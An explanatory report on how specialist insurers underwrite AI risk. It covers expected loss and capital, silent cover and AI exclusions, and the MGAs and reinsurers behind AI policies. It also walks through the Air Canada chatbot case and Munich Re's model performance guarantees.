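# Specialist AI insurers and how they underwrite AI risk

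## What an insurer must know before it covers an AI system

AI insurance pays for losses caused by AI failures, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy or a model putting the wrong price on a house. A small group of specialist insurers sells it. Before agreeing to a policy, they must decide whether to take the risk, on what terms and at what price. This decision is called underwriting, and its principles are much older than AI.

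Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, a page about the German company's AI cover, gives the example of a large regional bank that lends against homes. The bank used to pay valuers to price each property first, and its professional indemnity policy, which covers mistakes in professional work, protected it when a valuation was too high. Now the bank wants to use its own AI model instead. If the model values a $330,000 house at $400,000, the bank lends too much, and if the borrower stops paying, the sale of the house will not cover the debt.

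### Expected loss, premium and capital

Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loans a year, and on 5 of them the model overvalues the home, the borrower defaults and the bank loses $60,000 per loan. The expected loss is the number of loans times the probability of a loss times its severity, or 10,000 × 0.0005 × $60,000 = $300,000 a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposed price for insuring AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) on the same calculation.

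The premium, which the bank pays up front, has to exceed the expected loss because the insurer must also pay its staff and investors. The deductible is the part of a loss the bank bears before the insurer pays anything, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $2 million, the bank would bear $3 million of the losses in a year when they totaled $5 million.

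Besides collecting premiums, an insurer must hold capital to cover years that turn out worse than expected. Regulators typically want enough to survive a 1-in-200 year. The amount depends heavily on how much total losses can vary from year to year. Suppose the insurer covers 100 such banks, with a million loans in all, and each bad loan is an independent accident. It expects 500 losses, costing $30 million. When N loans each go wrong with probability p, the number of losses has a standard deviation of √(Np(1−p)), here about 22. The 1-in-200 year is roughly 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so the insurer needs about $3.5 million of capital.

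A single risk with a 1-in-100 chance each year of losing $30 million has an expected annual loss of $300,000, the same as one bank's. But an insurer with only this risk needs nearly $30 million of capital, because the 1-in-200 standard requires it to be able to cover a loss this likely. If investors want 8% a year on that capital, the premium must include about $2.4 million for them and $300,000 for claims, a total of about nine times the expected loss. For the 100 banks, the same 8% return adds less than 1% to the premium.

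This is why insurers prefer many small independent losses to one large loss, even when the average total is the same. They can reduce the risk from a large loss by also covering unrelated risks, but only up to a point. Trout and colleagues note that when one loss could be far larger than everything else an insurer covers, each extra policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

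### Whose loss it is, and what the bank knows that the insurer does not

The shortfall on a repossessed house is the bank's own loss, which insurers call a first-party loss. The same model can also make the bank liable to other people. A buyer who overpaid because they relied on the bank's valuation might sue, or applicants from one district might show that they were refused mortgages because the model undervalued their homes. Liability insurance pays damages in such cases, and usually legal fees too.

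Liability is harder to estimate than the bank's own losses, which are recorded in its books. It depends on what courts decide the bank owes to others, and one ruling can change what every bank with a similar model could owe.

A bank knows more about its model than its insurer does, and this causes trouble before the policy begins as well as after. Two banks might submit similar application forms, though one checks its model's valuations against those of human valuers every month and expects to lose $100,000 a year, while the other never checks and expects to lose $500,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each the average, $300,000. The careful bank sees that it is overpaying and leaves, leaving the insurer with expected losses of $500,000 and a premium of $300,000, a problem economists call adverse selection.

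AI systems seem prone to it, because products that look alike can differ greatly underneath. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar capability and age from different companies. The results varied widely, apparently in large part because the companies' safeguards differed.

Moral hazard is the change in behaviour that insurance causes. Once insured, the bank may drop the monthly checks, or let the model value the odd rural properties it used to send to a person. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes how full cover weakens an AI agent provider's reasons to invest in safety, and how insured users may put agents to work where more is at stake. Its remedies include coinsurance, under which the policyholder bears a fixed share of every loss. A deductible has a similar effect on small losses, but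 does little to restrain a bank once a loss exceeds it.

### The tests of insurability

The insurance theorist Baruch Berliner set out eight criteria for an insurable risk in 1982, and scholars have since applied them to one new danger after another. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, worked through them with 994 recorded cyber losses and found the main obstacles in losses that were interrelated, data that were scarce and insurers who knew too little about their customers. For AI, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense the eight to six:

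1. The loss happens by chance.
2. The insurer can assess its probability and severity.
3. Losses are independent of one another.
4. The largest possible loss has a bound.
5. The premium is acceptable to both sides.
6. The loss does not come from an intentional act or from moral hazard.

Few risks pass or fail outright. Insurability is a matter of degree, and it also depends on how much risk a particular insurer wants.

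The bank's valuation errors are a matter of chance as long as nobody knows which loans they will affect. This is true even if the model gives the same wrong figure for the same flat every time, because chance still determines which homes come up for valuation and which borrowers default. But if the bank discovers that its model overvalues farmhouses by 8% and keeps using it for them, the next loss on a farmhouse loan is hardly an accident. A loan officer who enters an extra bedroom to get a loan approved would fail the test on intentional acts even more clearly.

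The bank seems strongest on probability and severity. It can compare the model's valuations with thousands of actual sale prices to count the large errors, and its repossession records show how much such an error costs. Few AI systems have such good records. Trout and colleagues argue that past losses from AI agents quickly become a poor guide to future losses, because the length of task an agent can finish unaided doubles roughly every four months. Even if the bank keeps its model unchanged, the housing market may change, and the model may perform differently on the new data than it did in testing. This is known as drift.

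Independence is the test that insurance for home valuation models is most likely to fail. Leung and colleagues rate drift as meeting all six tests, because such failures are often independent from one deployment to the next. That looks generous for home valuation. A model that learned from years of rising prices will tend to overvalue homes across the whole market when prices fall, and borrowers default more often in those years. If a slump multiplied the loss rate by ten at all 100 banks, the insurer in the example would owe $300 million in a year for which it had set aside $33.5 million. If the banks shared a supplier, that would add another common cause of losses. Leung and colleagues find that the dependence of many companies on a few general-purpose models fails the tests for independence, bounded maximum loss and premium.

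The bank cannot lose much more on its own loans than it lent. Liability losses have no such ceiling, so the insurer relies on the policy limit. That limit caps what one bank can claim, but the insurer could still face claims from 100 banks at once.

Whether the bank will accept the premium depends on how much the model saves it. If valuers cost $400 a home, the model saves $4 million a year, and a $500,000 premium is easy to justify. A $2.7 million premium, the price of the single large risk above, would take about two thirds of the saving. Trout and colleagues cite a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, in which over 90% of business leaders saw a need for insurance tailored to generative AI and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for it. Fewer may actually buy it, since answering the survey didn't commit them to paying.

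*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives another common list of criteria, which adds a requirement missing from the six, that a loss be definite as to time, place, amount and cause. This matters for the bank because when a house sells for less than its valuation three years later, the valuation may have been wrong or the market may have fallen. In Munich Re's example, the test is whether the value was too high on the date of signing, which deals with this problem.

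### Silent cover and the move to exclude AI

When people did the valuing, the bank didn't need a special policy because its professional indemnity insurance covered the mistake. If a model makes the same mistake, whether the policy pays depends on wording that wasn't written with models in mind. Insurers use the term "silent cover" when a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, so it may or may not pay.

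For years most AI losses fell into this gap. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how general liability, professional liability and cyber policies absorbed them because their wording didn't exclude them. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* points out that which policy applies can depend on how the claimant frames the case. An overvaluation looks like a professional error, but it would look like a cyber loss if someone had broken into the bank's systems and fed the model false sale prices. A complaint that the model disfavoured certain applicants would look like discrimination.

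Insurers collected no premium for this exposure and cannot see how much of it they hold. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. The figure deserves some caution because their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit AI cover. There is little doubt that silent cover is common, though, since Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found most insurers still silent on AI in September.

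Insurers faced a similar problem with hacking. After the NotPetya malware of 2017 caused cyber losses under policies not written to cover them, Lloyd's of London required property policies to either expressly include cyber losses or exclude them. Many insurers' first response to AI has been to exclude it. Lyons explains their reasoning with the example of a factory whose AI inspection camera is slightly out of adjustment. A human inspector might pass one bad part, but the camera passes the whole run. Thousands of identical claims follow, and insurers have little loss history from which to price them.

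The most visible exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that drafts the standard forms on which most US general liability insurers build. In January 2026 three optional endorsements, or add-on clauses, took effect:

| Form | What it removes from general liability cover, where the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
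| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and completed work |

W. R. Berkley, a large US commercial insurer, went further with what it calls an absolute exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. According to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, the exclusion bars claims arising out of any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. It defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions.

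The ISO forms would barely affect the bank. General liability insurance deals mainly with injury and damage, while an overvaluation causes only financial loss, and a model that outputs a price doesn't fit easily into a definition of generative AI built around text, images and code. Berkley's exclusion, by contrast, clearly describes the bank's model, and it appears in the kind of policy the bank used to rely on. Leung and colleagues checked 55 types of AI threat against the published wordings and found that Berkley's form excludes 39 and the ISO forms exclude 3, though they warn that a broad reading of ISO's "arising out of" would exclude many more.

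Courts may not enforce the broadest AI exclusions as written, because they generally read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. Policyholder Pulse, which argues the policyholder's side, adds that an exclusion cannot eliminate the cover a customer paid for. An absolute AI exclusion comes close to doing so if nearly everything the customer's company does involves some AI.

The number of policies that carry these clauses is harder to establish than the headlines suggest. The best count is of filings, which are insurers' requests to state regulators for permission to use a form. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there were none. By April, according to *ISO's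 generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had joined Berkley in filing the ISO forms or their own. That article's title confuses filings with policies.

An insurer may file a form and never use it. The Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, written for insurance agents, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case. It also reports that early in the year, seven insurers made more than 60% of the generative AI exclusion filings, and that about 40% of the filings concerned umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a first policy runs out. In July, Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, asked Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, how many insurers were adopting them,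 but Lam did not know. Permission to exclude AI is now widespread in the United States, but nobody has published a count of the policies that exclude it.

Insurers are also acting before they have suffered many losses. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lawsuits are growing faster. Trout and colleagues count about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140% from the year before.

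A company whose insurer excludes AI from its existing policy can go without cover for AI losses or look for affirmative cover, a policy that expressly includes them. Exclusions therefore send customers to the specialists, and Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the cover they have lost. But the specialist market predates ISO's exclusion forms by years. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, for customers who wanted proof that a model would do what its maker promised.

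## The firms that sell AI cover and whose money stands behind it

Munich Re assesses an AI model and pays any claim from its own capital. Most of the newer specialists are managing general agents (MGAs), firms that select and price risks for insurers, which put up the capital and pay the claims.

### One policy, from buyer to reinsurer

Suppose a US retailer has put a vendor's chatbot on its website, and its general liability insurer adds a generative AI exclusion at renewal. The retailer's broker, who earns a commission on any policy the retailer buys, searches the market and approaches Testudo, an MGA that covers claims over generative AI. Testudo asks about the underlying model, what the chatbot does and the retailer's business. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that Testudo can produce a quote from such information within an hour.

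Testudo can commit to that price because it is a coverholder at Lloyd's of London. Lloyd's is a market of syndicates, which are pools of capital that take on risks. A coverholder is an outside firm that syndicates allow to issue policies for them. Their contract, called a binding authority, sets the kinds of customer the coverholder may accept and the most it may commit. Agent Insured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* describes how Armilla, an MGA in Toronto, applies the syndicates' criteria and limits to each customer.

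Apollo, Atrium and QBE pay the claims on policies sold by Testudo. According to Atrium, Testudo can offer up to $9.25 million of cover per customer, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re helped it secure the capital. Insurers that share a policy at Lloyd's are each liable only for their own share. If the three held equal shares and an insured retailer lost a $3 million lawsuit, each would owe $1 million, less its part of the deductible. If Atrium had passed half its share of the risk and premium to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, the reinsurer would pay half of what Atrium owed.

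The broker and Testudo both earn money when the retailer buys the policy, and neither owes anything when someone sues the retailer.

### Who loses when the judgement is poor

An MGA usually earns a percentage of each premium. On a $100,000 premium, for example, the broker might keep 15% and the MGA 20%, leaving $65,000 for the insurers. (These percentages are illustrative, since neither Armilla nor Testudo gives its commission in its announcements.) If the customer is careless and its expected claims are $150,000, the insurers should expect to lose $85,000 on the policy, but the MGA still earns $20,000 that it would not get if it turned the customer down.

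Insurers often try to correct this by paying the MGA a profit commission, which is a share of the total profit on its policies. With a 20% share, accepting the careless customer costs the MGA $17,000 of profit commission, so it still comes out $3,000 ahead. With a 30% share, it would lose $25,500, and refusing the customer would be the better choice. But if the other policies are already losing money, there is no profit to share, so accepting one more bad customer costs the MGA nothing.

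An MGA's dependence on insurers is a stronger restraint, because it has nothing to sell without their backing. Insurers can audit its files, narrow its authority or decline to renew that authority. But this discipline depends on claims, and liability claims can take years to arrive. Leung and colleagues note that Armilla and AIUC have sold AI liability cover for less than two policy years, and that no AI product in their survey has a published record of how its losses developed. For now, insurers have to judge these MGAs mostly on their methods.

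The insurers that back MGAs are also poorly placed to check their work. Chaucer, Armilla's lead insurer, said in Armilla (2025) that it valued the MGA's "distinct technical insight". An insurer that hires an MGA because it cannot test a model itself will also struggle to tell whether the MGA tested it well. The gap in knowledge between a bank and its insurer therefore also exists between the MGA and the insurer backing it.

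Munich Re's partnership with the specialist insurer Mosaic divides the work differently. According to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026), Mosaic sells and underwrites the policies, while Munich Re supplies the technical expertise and the reinsurance. Mosaic's underwriters still decide which customers to accept, but they use Munich Re's method for judging models, and Munich Re shares the losses if that method is poor.

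AIUC, a US start-up, combines even more roles. Insurance Journal (2025) reported at AIUC's launch that the company tests AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and ties the price and availability of cover to the result. This gives developers a financial reason to fix what the tests find. But a lenient audit would bring AIUC more customers, while the insurers behind it would pay for the extra failures.

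### The market in late 2026

Munich Re's aiSure supports a performance guarantee, a promise to pay if a model's measured performance falls below an agreed threshold. Michael von Gablenz, who runs Munich Re's AI insurance, told Risk & Insurance in *AI Risk Is Here* that the company counts as AI any statistical model that produces an output or acts autonomously. Munich Re now reaches AI vendors worldwide through Mosaic. Its subsidiary HSB sells small businesses a policy that covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury.

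Armilla began with guarantees too. GARP, an association of risk managers, describes a guarantee for AI vendors with a group of reinsurers behind it, sold alongside a liability policy for companies that deploy AI. According to Lloyd's, Armilla designed both products in the market's accelerator programme and secured capital from syndicates while there. It launched the liability policy in April 2025, and in January 2026 Armilla (2026) raised the limit to $25 million per organisation. The policy now names six kinds of loss:

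- financial loss to others from a model's errors, including hallucination and drift
- harmful output, such as defamation or a leaked trade secret
- wrong decisions by AI agents, or their misuse of tools
- disclosure of private data without a break-in
- damage to other people's property
- defence costs and insurable fines under AI laws

Armilla calls this an "all risks" policy, which in insurance normally means that it covers everything it doesn't exclude. The coverage therefore depends on the exclusions, and the announcement doesn't list any.

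In February 2026 Armilla and Chaucer launched Vanguard AI, which combines two complementary policies. Chaucer's policy covers losses from break-ins, outages and failures of technology services, while Armilla's covers losses from faulty model behavior when no cyber event has occurred (Armilla, 2026). Rules agreed in advance divide a mixed loss between the policies according to the harm, which should spare the customer the usual argument over which insurer pays. Such rules are probably easier to agree on when Chaucer has money behind both policies.

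Testudo has a narrower market. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* said before Testudo's launch that it would cover companies using a vendor's generative AI, but not yet the vendors or anyone who customises a foundation model for sale. Testudo's reason was that vendors already have technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which is professional liability cover for technology companies. It also promised buyers no lengthy audits, which makes the policy easy to buy but leaves Testudo relying more on information from outside the customer, such as its database of lawsuits.

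Claims to be first in this market are somewhat overstated. TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises a technology talk show, presented AIUC's February deal with the voice company ElevenLabs as the world's first AI insurance policy, but Munich Re had begun selling AI cover eight years earlier. In June the MGA Mayflower and the insurer Hadron launched an AI liability programme that Jimenez-Sanchez (2026), in *Mayflower and Hadron launch US dedicated affirmative AI liability program*, called the first of its kind in the United States, although Testudo had been selling to US companies since January. Mayflower's programme does differ in covering E&O, employment practices and directors' and officers' liability together.

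Established insurers are mostly adding AI wording to policies they already sell. In June, CFC (2026) announced new wording for seven products, naming hallucination, AI-generated content and drift. Beazley confirmed on 17 September that its cyber and technology E&O policies cover AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). But Rosanes (2026), in *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*, found that Beazley's new clause dealt with attackers' use of AI and left questions open about the customer's own use.

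Beazley answered some of them eight days later. Insurance Journal reported two additions, one for companies that have to suspend a malfunctioning AI system and another for regulatory investigations or fines after unintentional misuse. The shutdown cover is unusual because it pays for a decision that prevents a larger loss. Without it, a company that would lose a week's revenue by switching off a faulty pricing model may leave it running. Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) says the cover includes business interruption and lost earnings.

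The table compares the main products.

| Product and date | Buyer | Trigger | Main exclusions | Limit | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure, 2018 | AI vendors and companies using AI | Performance falls below the agreed threshold | Errors within the agreed threshold | Set for each guarantee | Munich Re |
| Mosaic with Munich Re, February 2026 | AI developers and vendors | Model misses defined performance standards | Outages, breaches and negligent deployment, left to other policies | 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars | Mosaic, with Munich Re as reinsurer |
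| HSB, March 2026 | Small businesses | Injury, property damage or advertising injury involving AI | Purely financial loss is not among the listed harms | Standard commercial limits | Munich Re group |
| Armilla AI liability, April 2025 | AI start-ups to Fortune 1000 companies | Claim or investigation over the six kinds of loss above | None announced | $25 million | Lloyd's underwriters, including Chaucer |
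| Vanguard AI, February 2026 | Companies wanting cyber, technology and AI cover together | Cyber or technology failure; AI failure without a cyber event | AI policy leaves cyber events to Chaucer's policy | $25 million or more for AI, $10 million for cyber | Chaucer and other Lloyd's underwriters |
| AIUC, July 2025; ElevenLabs policy February 2026 | Vendors of AI agents and their customers | An agent causes harm, for example by hallucinating or leaking data | Terms depend on the audit | $50 million | Partner insurers |
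| Testudo, January 2026 | US companies using vendors' generative AI | Third-party claim over AI output, made while the policy runs | AI developers and vendors | $9.25 million | Apollo, Atrium and QBE |
| Beazley additions, September 2026 | Its cyber and technology E&O customers | AI-enabled attack, shutdown of faulty AI, or regulatory action | Deliberate misuse | Within the existing policy | Beazley |
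| CFC wording, June 2026 | Holders of seven CFC policies | The policy's usual trigger, with AI named | Those of the existing policy | Within the existing policy | Lloyd's insurers |

The figures for Armilla, Vanguard AI and Testudo come from the firms or their backers. AIUC's $50 million figure is less certain because it comes from Leung and colleagues' catalogue. According to TBPN Digest, AIUC relies on the balance sheets of existing insurers, so it is unclear who would pay a large claim. The description of HSB's limits comes from Agent Insured, an unsigned website.

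Fewer companies finance these products than the number of brands suggests. Munich Re backs the products in the first three rows, and Chaucer backs those in the next two. Apollo supports Testudo and also sells liability cover for autonomous systems through its own syndicate, ibott.

The limits are also small beside the biggest AI claims. Ross cites the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in September 2025 over pirated books, which is 60 times Armilla's limit. Inside older policies the amounts can be much smaller. Life Insurance International reports that under QBE's wording, a $5 million cyber policy would pay only about $250,000 for "LLMjacking", in which criminals run up charges on a company's language model. This cap within the larger policy, called a sub-limit, confirms that the risk is covered but reduces the cover by about 95%. QBE is restricting one AI risk in its own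 cyber policies while helping Testudo insure others.

### The Air Canada chatbot under three policies

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees.

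Suppose first that the chatbot's vendor had given the airline a performance guarantee backed by an insurer. The vendor promises that at least 97% of answers about fares will match the airline's rules, and payment depends on a monthly test of 1,000 answers. If 980 are right, the guarantee pays nothing, even if Moffatt received one of the 20 wrong answers. If only 900 are right, the insurer pays the vendor, which compensates the airline, even if no passenger has complained.

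An AI liability policy fits Moffatt's complaint much better. Armilla covers financial loss that a model's inaccuracies cause to other people, and Testudo covers loss from misstatements in AI output. But a company as large as Air Canada would normally have a deductible far above C$812, so it would pay this claim itself. If the chatbot had given the same answer to 10,000 passengers and each was owed C$650, the total would be C$6.5 million. The insurer would pay C$6.4 million of that if a C$100,000 deductible applied once to the whole series, but nothing if the deductible applied to each claim. Insurers use clauses to define when related claims count as one, and for a chatbot these clauses could matter more than the headline limit.

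The airline's response could also affect the cover. Liability policies commonly exclude debts that a company takes on by contract, and some exclude refunds of its own charges. A tribunal's award for misrepresentation is damages, but if Air Canada had honoured the chatbot's promise just to keep the customer happy, the insurer could have called that a business decision and refused to pay. Once the airline knew of the fault, later claims would hardly look accidental, as with the bank's farmhouse loans.

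An ordinary professional liability (E&O) policy pays when a customer suffers loss from a negligent error in the policyholder's professional services. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care over what its chatbot told people. But an airline's business is carrying passengers, and an insurer could argue that answering questions about fares is not a professional service. A travel agency with the same chatbot would have a much stronger claim, because it sells advice about fares. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* accepts that a model's wrong advice may still be an E&O loss. The airline and the travel agency would both probably get nothing if their policies carried W. R. Berkley's absolute AI exclusion.

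In its 2025 announcement, Armilla emphasizes a trigger based on underperformance and tells companies to protect themselves "regardless of fault". This helps less than it seems to, because a liability policy pays what the policyholder legally owes, and Air Canada owed Moffatt money because it was negligent. But with this trigger, Air Canada wouldn't also have to show that its chatbot was performing a professional service.

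The definition of AI could rule out a claim under an AI policy. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Moffatt used it weeks before ChatGPT was released. If the chatbot followed a badly written script, it wasn't a statistical model in Munich Re's sense, and a policy for generative AI wouldn't apply. Cover under the older professional liability policy at least wouldn't depend on how the wrong answer came about.

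### What insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues made the broadest attempt to map this market, comparing their 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products. The threats come mainly from security catalogues published by the non-profits OWASP and MITRE. Of the products, 14 are AI policies or additions, 6 are older types of policy, such as cyber and directors' and officers' insurance, and 6 are AI exclusions or expected exclusions.

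Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations by whether the product affirmatively covered the threat, was silent or unclear about it, excluded it, or had no public position. They used language models to help find sources and check consistency, but made the final decisions themselves. They discussed any disagreements and chose the more cautious code if they still couldn't agree.

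In 969 of the combinations the product had no relevant public position. Of the other 461, 243 were affirmative, 127 silent and 91 excluded. Leung and colleagues then sort the threats into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Affirmatively insured | Hallucination, copyright infringement, data disclosure, drift, bias |
| Silent | Employees using unapproved AI tools; attackers running up a company's AI bill |
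| Actively excluded | Much of what Berkley's exclusion and those for architects and engineers remove |
| Outside conventional private insurance | Agents whose design lets attackers steal data; companies exaggerating their use of AI; many companies depending on one model |

The tiers are not quite a scale from more to less insurable. As Leung and colleagues acknowledge, some insurers exclude threats that others readily cover, so the third tier reflects commercial choice. The last tier also mixes different problems. A company can redesign an agent so that it no longer combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out. Lying to investors about AI is an old kind of misconduct that insurance has never been meant to cover. Leung and colleagues see only dependence on a shared model as a new problem for insurance.

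The main limitation is that the coders worked from product pages, press releases, filings and news reports, and did not analyse the contracts customers sign. If a product page named "hallucination", they coded hallucination as covered. Leung and colleagues say that their affirmative count is an upper bound, and that requiring evidence from contracts would make it considerably smaller.

Their rules also favor vague promises, because a general phrase such as "AI agent failure" counts as affirmative cover for every threat it could plausibly include. AIUC scores 44 threats out of 55 and Armilla 30, while Munich Re, with the longest record and the most exact trigger, scores 12. A buyer who read these scores as quality rankings would be misled. The 53% affirmative share among the 461 positions doesn't measure the market either, since over half the products were sampled because they offered AI cover,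 and a tiny MGA counts as much as a whole line of business.

Leung and colleagues mention a companion paper that compares the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products affirmatively covered drift, which caused none of the recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent one. Public records probably undercount drift, because a model that slowly gets worse at detecting fraud costs its owner money without making the news, whereas a fake video call from a finance director attracts coverage. Still, insurers seem to have started with the failures they could define and measure, which are not necessarily the ones their customers suffer most often.

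### Will AI become a separate class of insurance?

Insurers sort risks into classes such as marine, motor and cyber, each with its own underwriters, wording and claims history. They disagree about whether AI should be a class of its own. *AI's great debate* (Waters, 2026) reports that Chris Moore of Apollo ibott argued at a conference in February that it should. He said underwriters look at AI only through their own class, and gaps open up between the classes while underwriters debate whether a loss falls under product, cyber, motor or general liability. He wants a single policy that wraps around all of these. He also warned that large AI companies will keep the risk themselves if nobody sells them the cover they need.

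Chaucer's head of cyber, Piers Tuggey, gave a different reason for separating AI cover when he announced Vanguard AI. He said that AI exposure distorts other types of cover that were never priced to include it. On this view, if cyber policies cover hallucination claims without saying so, careful companies will end up paying for other companies' chatbot errors. Separate limits also prevent an AI claim from using up the cover a company would need after a ransomware attack.

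The opposing view is that AI changes how losses happen more than it changes the kinds of loss. If a chatbot defames someone, for example, the loss is still defamation, which insurers have long covered. CFC's chief underwriting officer, Nick Line, calls AI "an accelerant of existing risk", and Chubb's guide for buyers calls it a multiplier of perils that insurers already cover. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* goes further and says that most AI losses are already covered, because professional, cyber and directors' policies have no AI exclusions. Berkley's exclusion shows that this claim is too broad.

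Claire Davey of the insurer Relm objected at the same conference that a small firm for which AI is a sideline still has to buy its main policies, and may not be able to afford another one for AI. She preferred to adapt existing products, but she didn't think that widening the definition of a "computer system" in a cyber policy would be enough. Customers worry about discrimination and intellectual property infringement, which technology and cyber policies often exclude.

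Everyone here recommends what their company sells. Armilla and Apollo ibott sell AI policies, and CFC sells the seven products it has amended. Chubb's position that AI merely multiplies familiar perils is harder to reconcile with the exclusions it has also filed for generative AI, since the natural response would be to charge more for those perils.

Armilla presents AI liability as a distinct risk, but its policy now includes traditional general liability cover, and most of the harms it lists could have appeared in a policy from the 1990s. Armilla differs more in how it assesses the customer. Each policy comes with an independent certification of the AI system, which an ordinary liability underwriter lacks the staff and tools to provide. The case for a separate class of insurance is strongest where that assessment changes the price. An AI vendor whose product might be wrong 1% or 10% of the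 time probably needs a specialist insurer, but a sentence in an existing policy seems good enough for a florist who uses a chatbot to answer emails.

A separate class would also need a boundary that claims staff can apply. In September the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that the two firms say each loss would engage different policies but don't specify which. If a company buys AI and cyber cover from unrelated insurers without allocation rules like Vanguard's, each insurer could tell it to claim from the other.

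Cyber insurance is a precedent both for AI cover becoming a separate class and for existing policies absorbing AI risks. It became its own class after insurers excluded hacking losses from property policies, and AI exclusions are now moving AI cover toward the same outcome. But Leung and colleagues point out that cyber insurance has since tended to expand to cover new kinds of attack. They expect it to remain the main cover for incidents in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, with AI policies paying for the losses it doesn't cover.

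The two forms will probably coexist for some time, with separate policies for AI vendors and heavy users and wording added to existing policies for most other companies. In October, *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) found that dedicated policies were gaining ground but much of the exposure still fell under older ones. *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* (Swift, 2026) reports that these older policies are likely to absorb a few large losses before AI becomes a separate class of insurance.

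## How Munich Re guarantees the performance of a model

According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company's first AI policy covered a model that detected fraud. Few companies wanted aiSure when it launched at the end of 2018. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that business picked up as machine learning spread, and that Munich Re formed a dedicated AI team in 2021. Munich Re underwriter Peter Bärnreuther told podcast hosts Deighan and Diesinger (2025), in *Insuring Non-Determinism*, that by October 2025 most of the company's cases came from IT security, with renewable energy second.

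The idea is similar to reinsurance. In *Insuring AI*, a talk to actuaries, Prosiegel, another Munich Re underwriter, compares a model's predictions to the policies an insurer has sold. The insurer expects some claims and buys reinsurance against an unusually bad year. A company that relies on a model likewise expects some errors, and aiSure pays if the model makes more than expected.

One early customer was Fraugster, a Berlin company that screened card payments for online shops. It promised to compensate the shops if chargebacks (payments reversed at the cardholder's request) were higher than expected. Great Lakes, an insurer that Munich Re owns, reimbursed Fraugster for that compensation. Munich Re's *Case Study* (2021) mentions exclusions, deductibles and a policy limit for this cover but gives no figures.

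### From the metric to the claim

Suppose a vendor sells a car maker a model that inspects gearboxes at the end of a production line. The model sometimes passes a faulty gearbox or rejects a good one, and a wrong decision costs the car maker $500 on average. The vendor wants to guarantee the model's performance and have Munich Re back the guarantee.

They begin by choosing a performance metric that tracks the money at stake. Fraugster's chargeback rate did this well because every chargeback cost a shop money. Another customer's model sorted harmful posts on social media so that moderators could deal with the worst first. Michael Berger, who ran Munich Re's AI team at the time, told Emerj that the loss in that case was the extra hours moderators had to work if the model did badly. For the gearboxes, the metric could be the share of decisions that are wrong.

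According to Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger* (2024), Munich Re can pay on this metric either for every error, from the first, or only once the error rate crosses a threshold. One vendor promised that its software for solar plants would find every fault and raise no false alarms, so any error triggered the guarantee. Under such a promise, the insurer pays for the errors the software would ordinarily make as well as any beyond those. Berger added that the customer doesn't have to show negligence.

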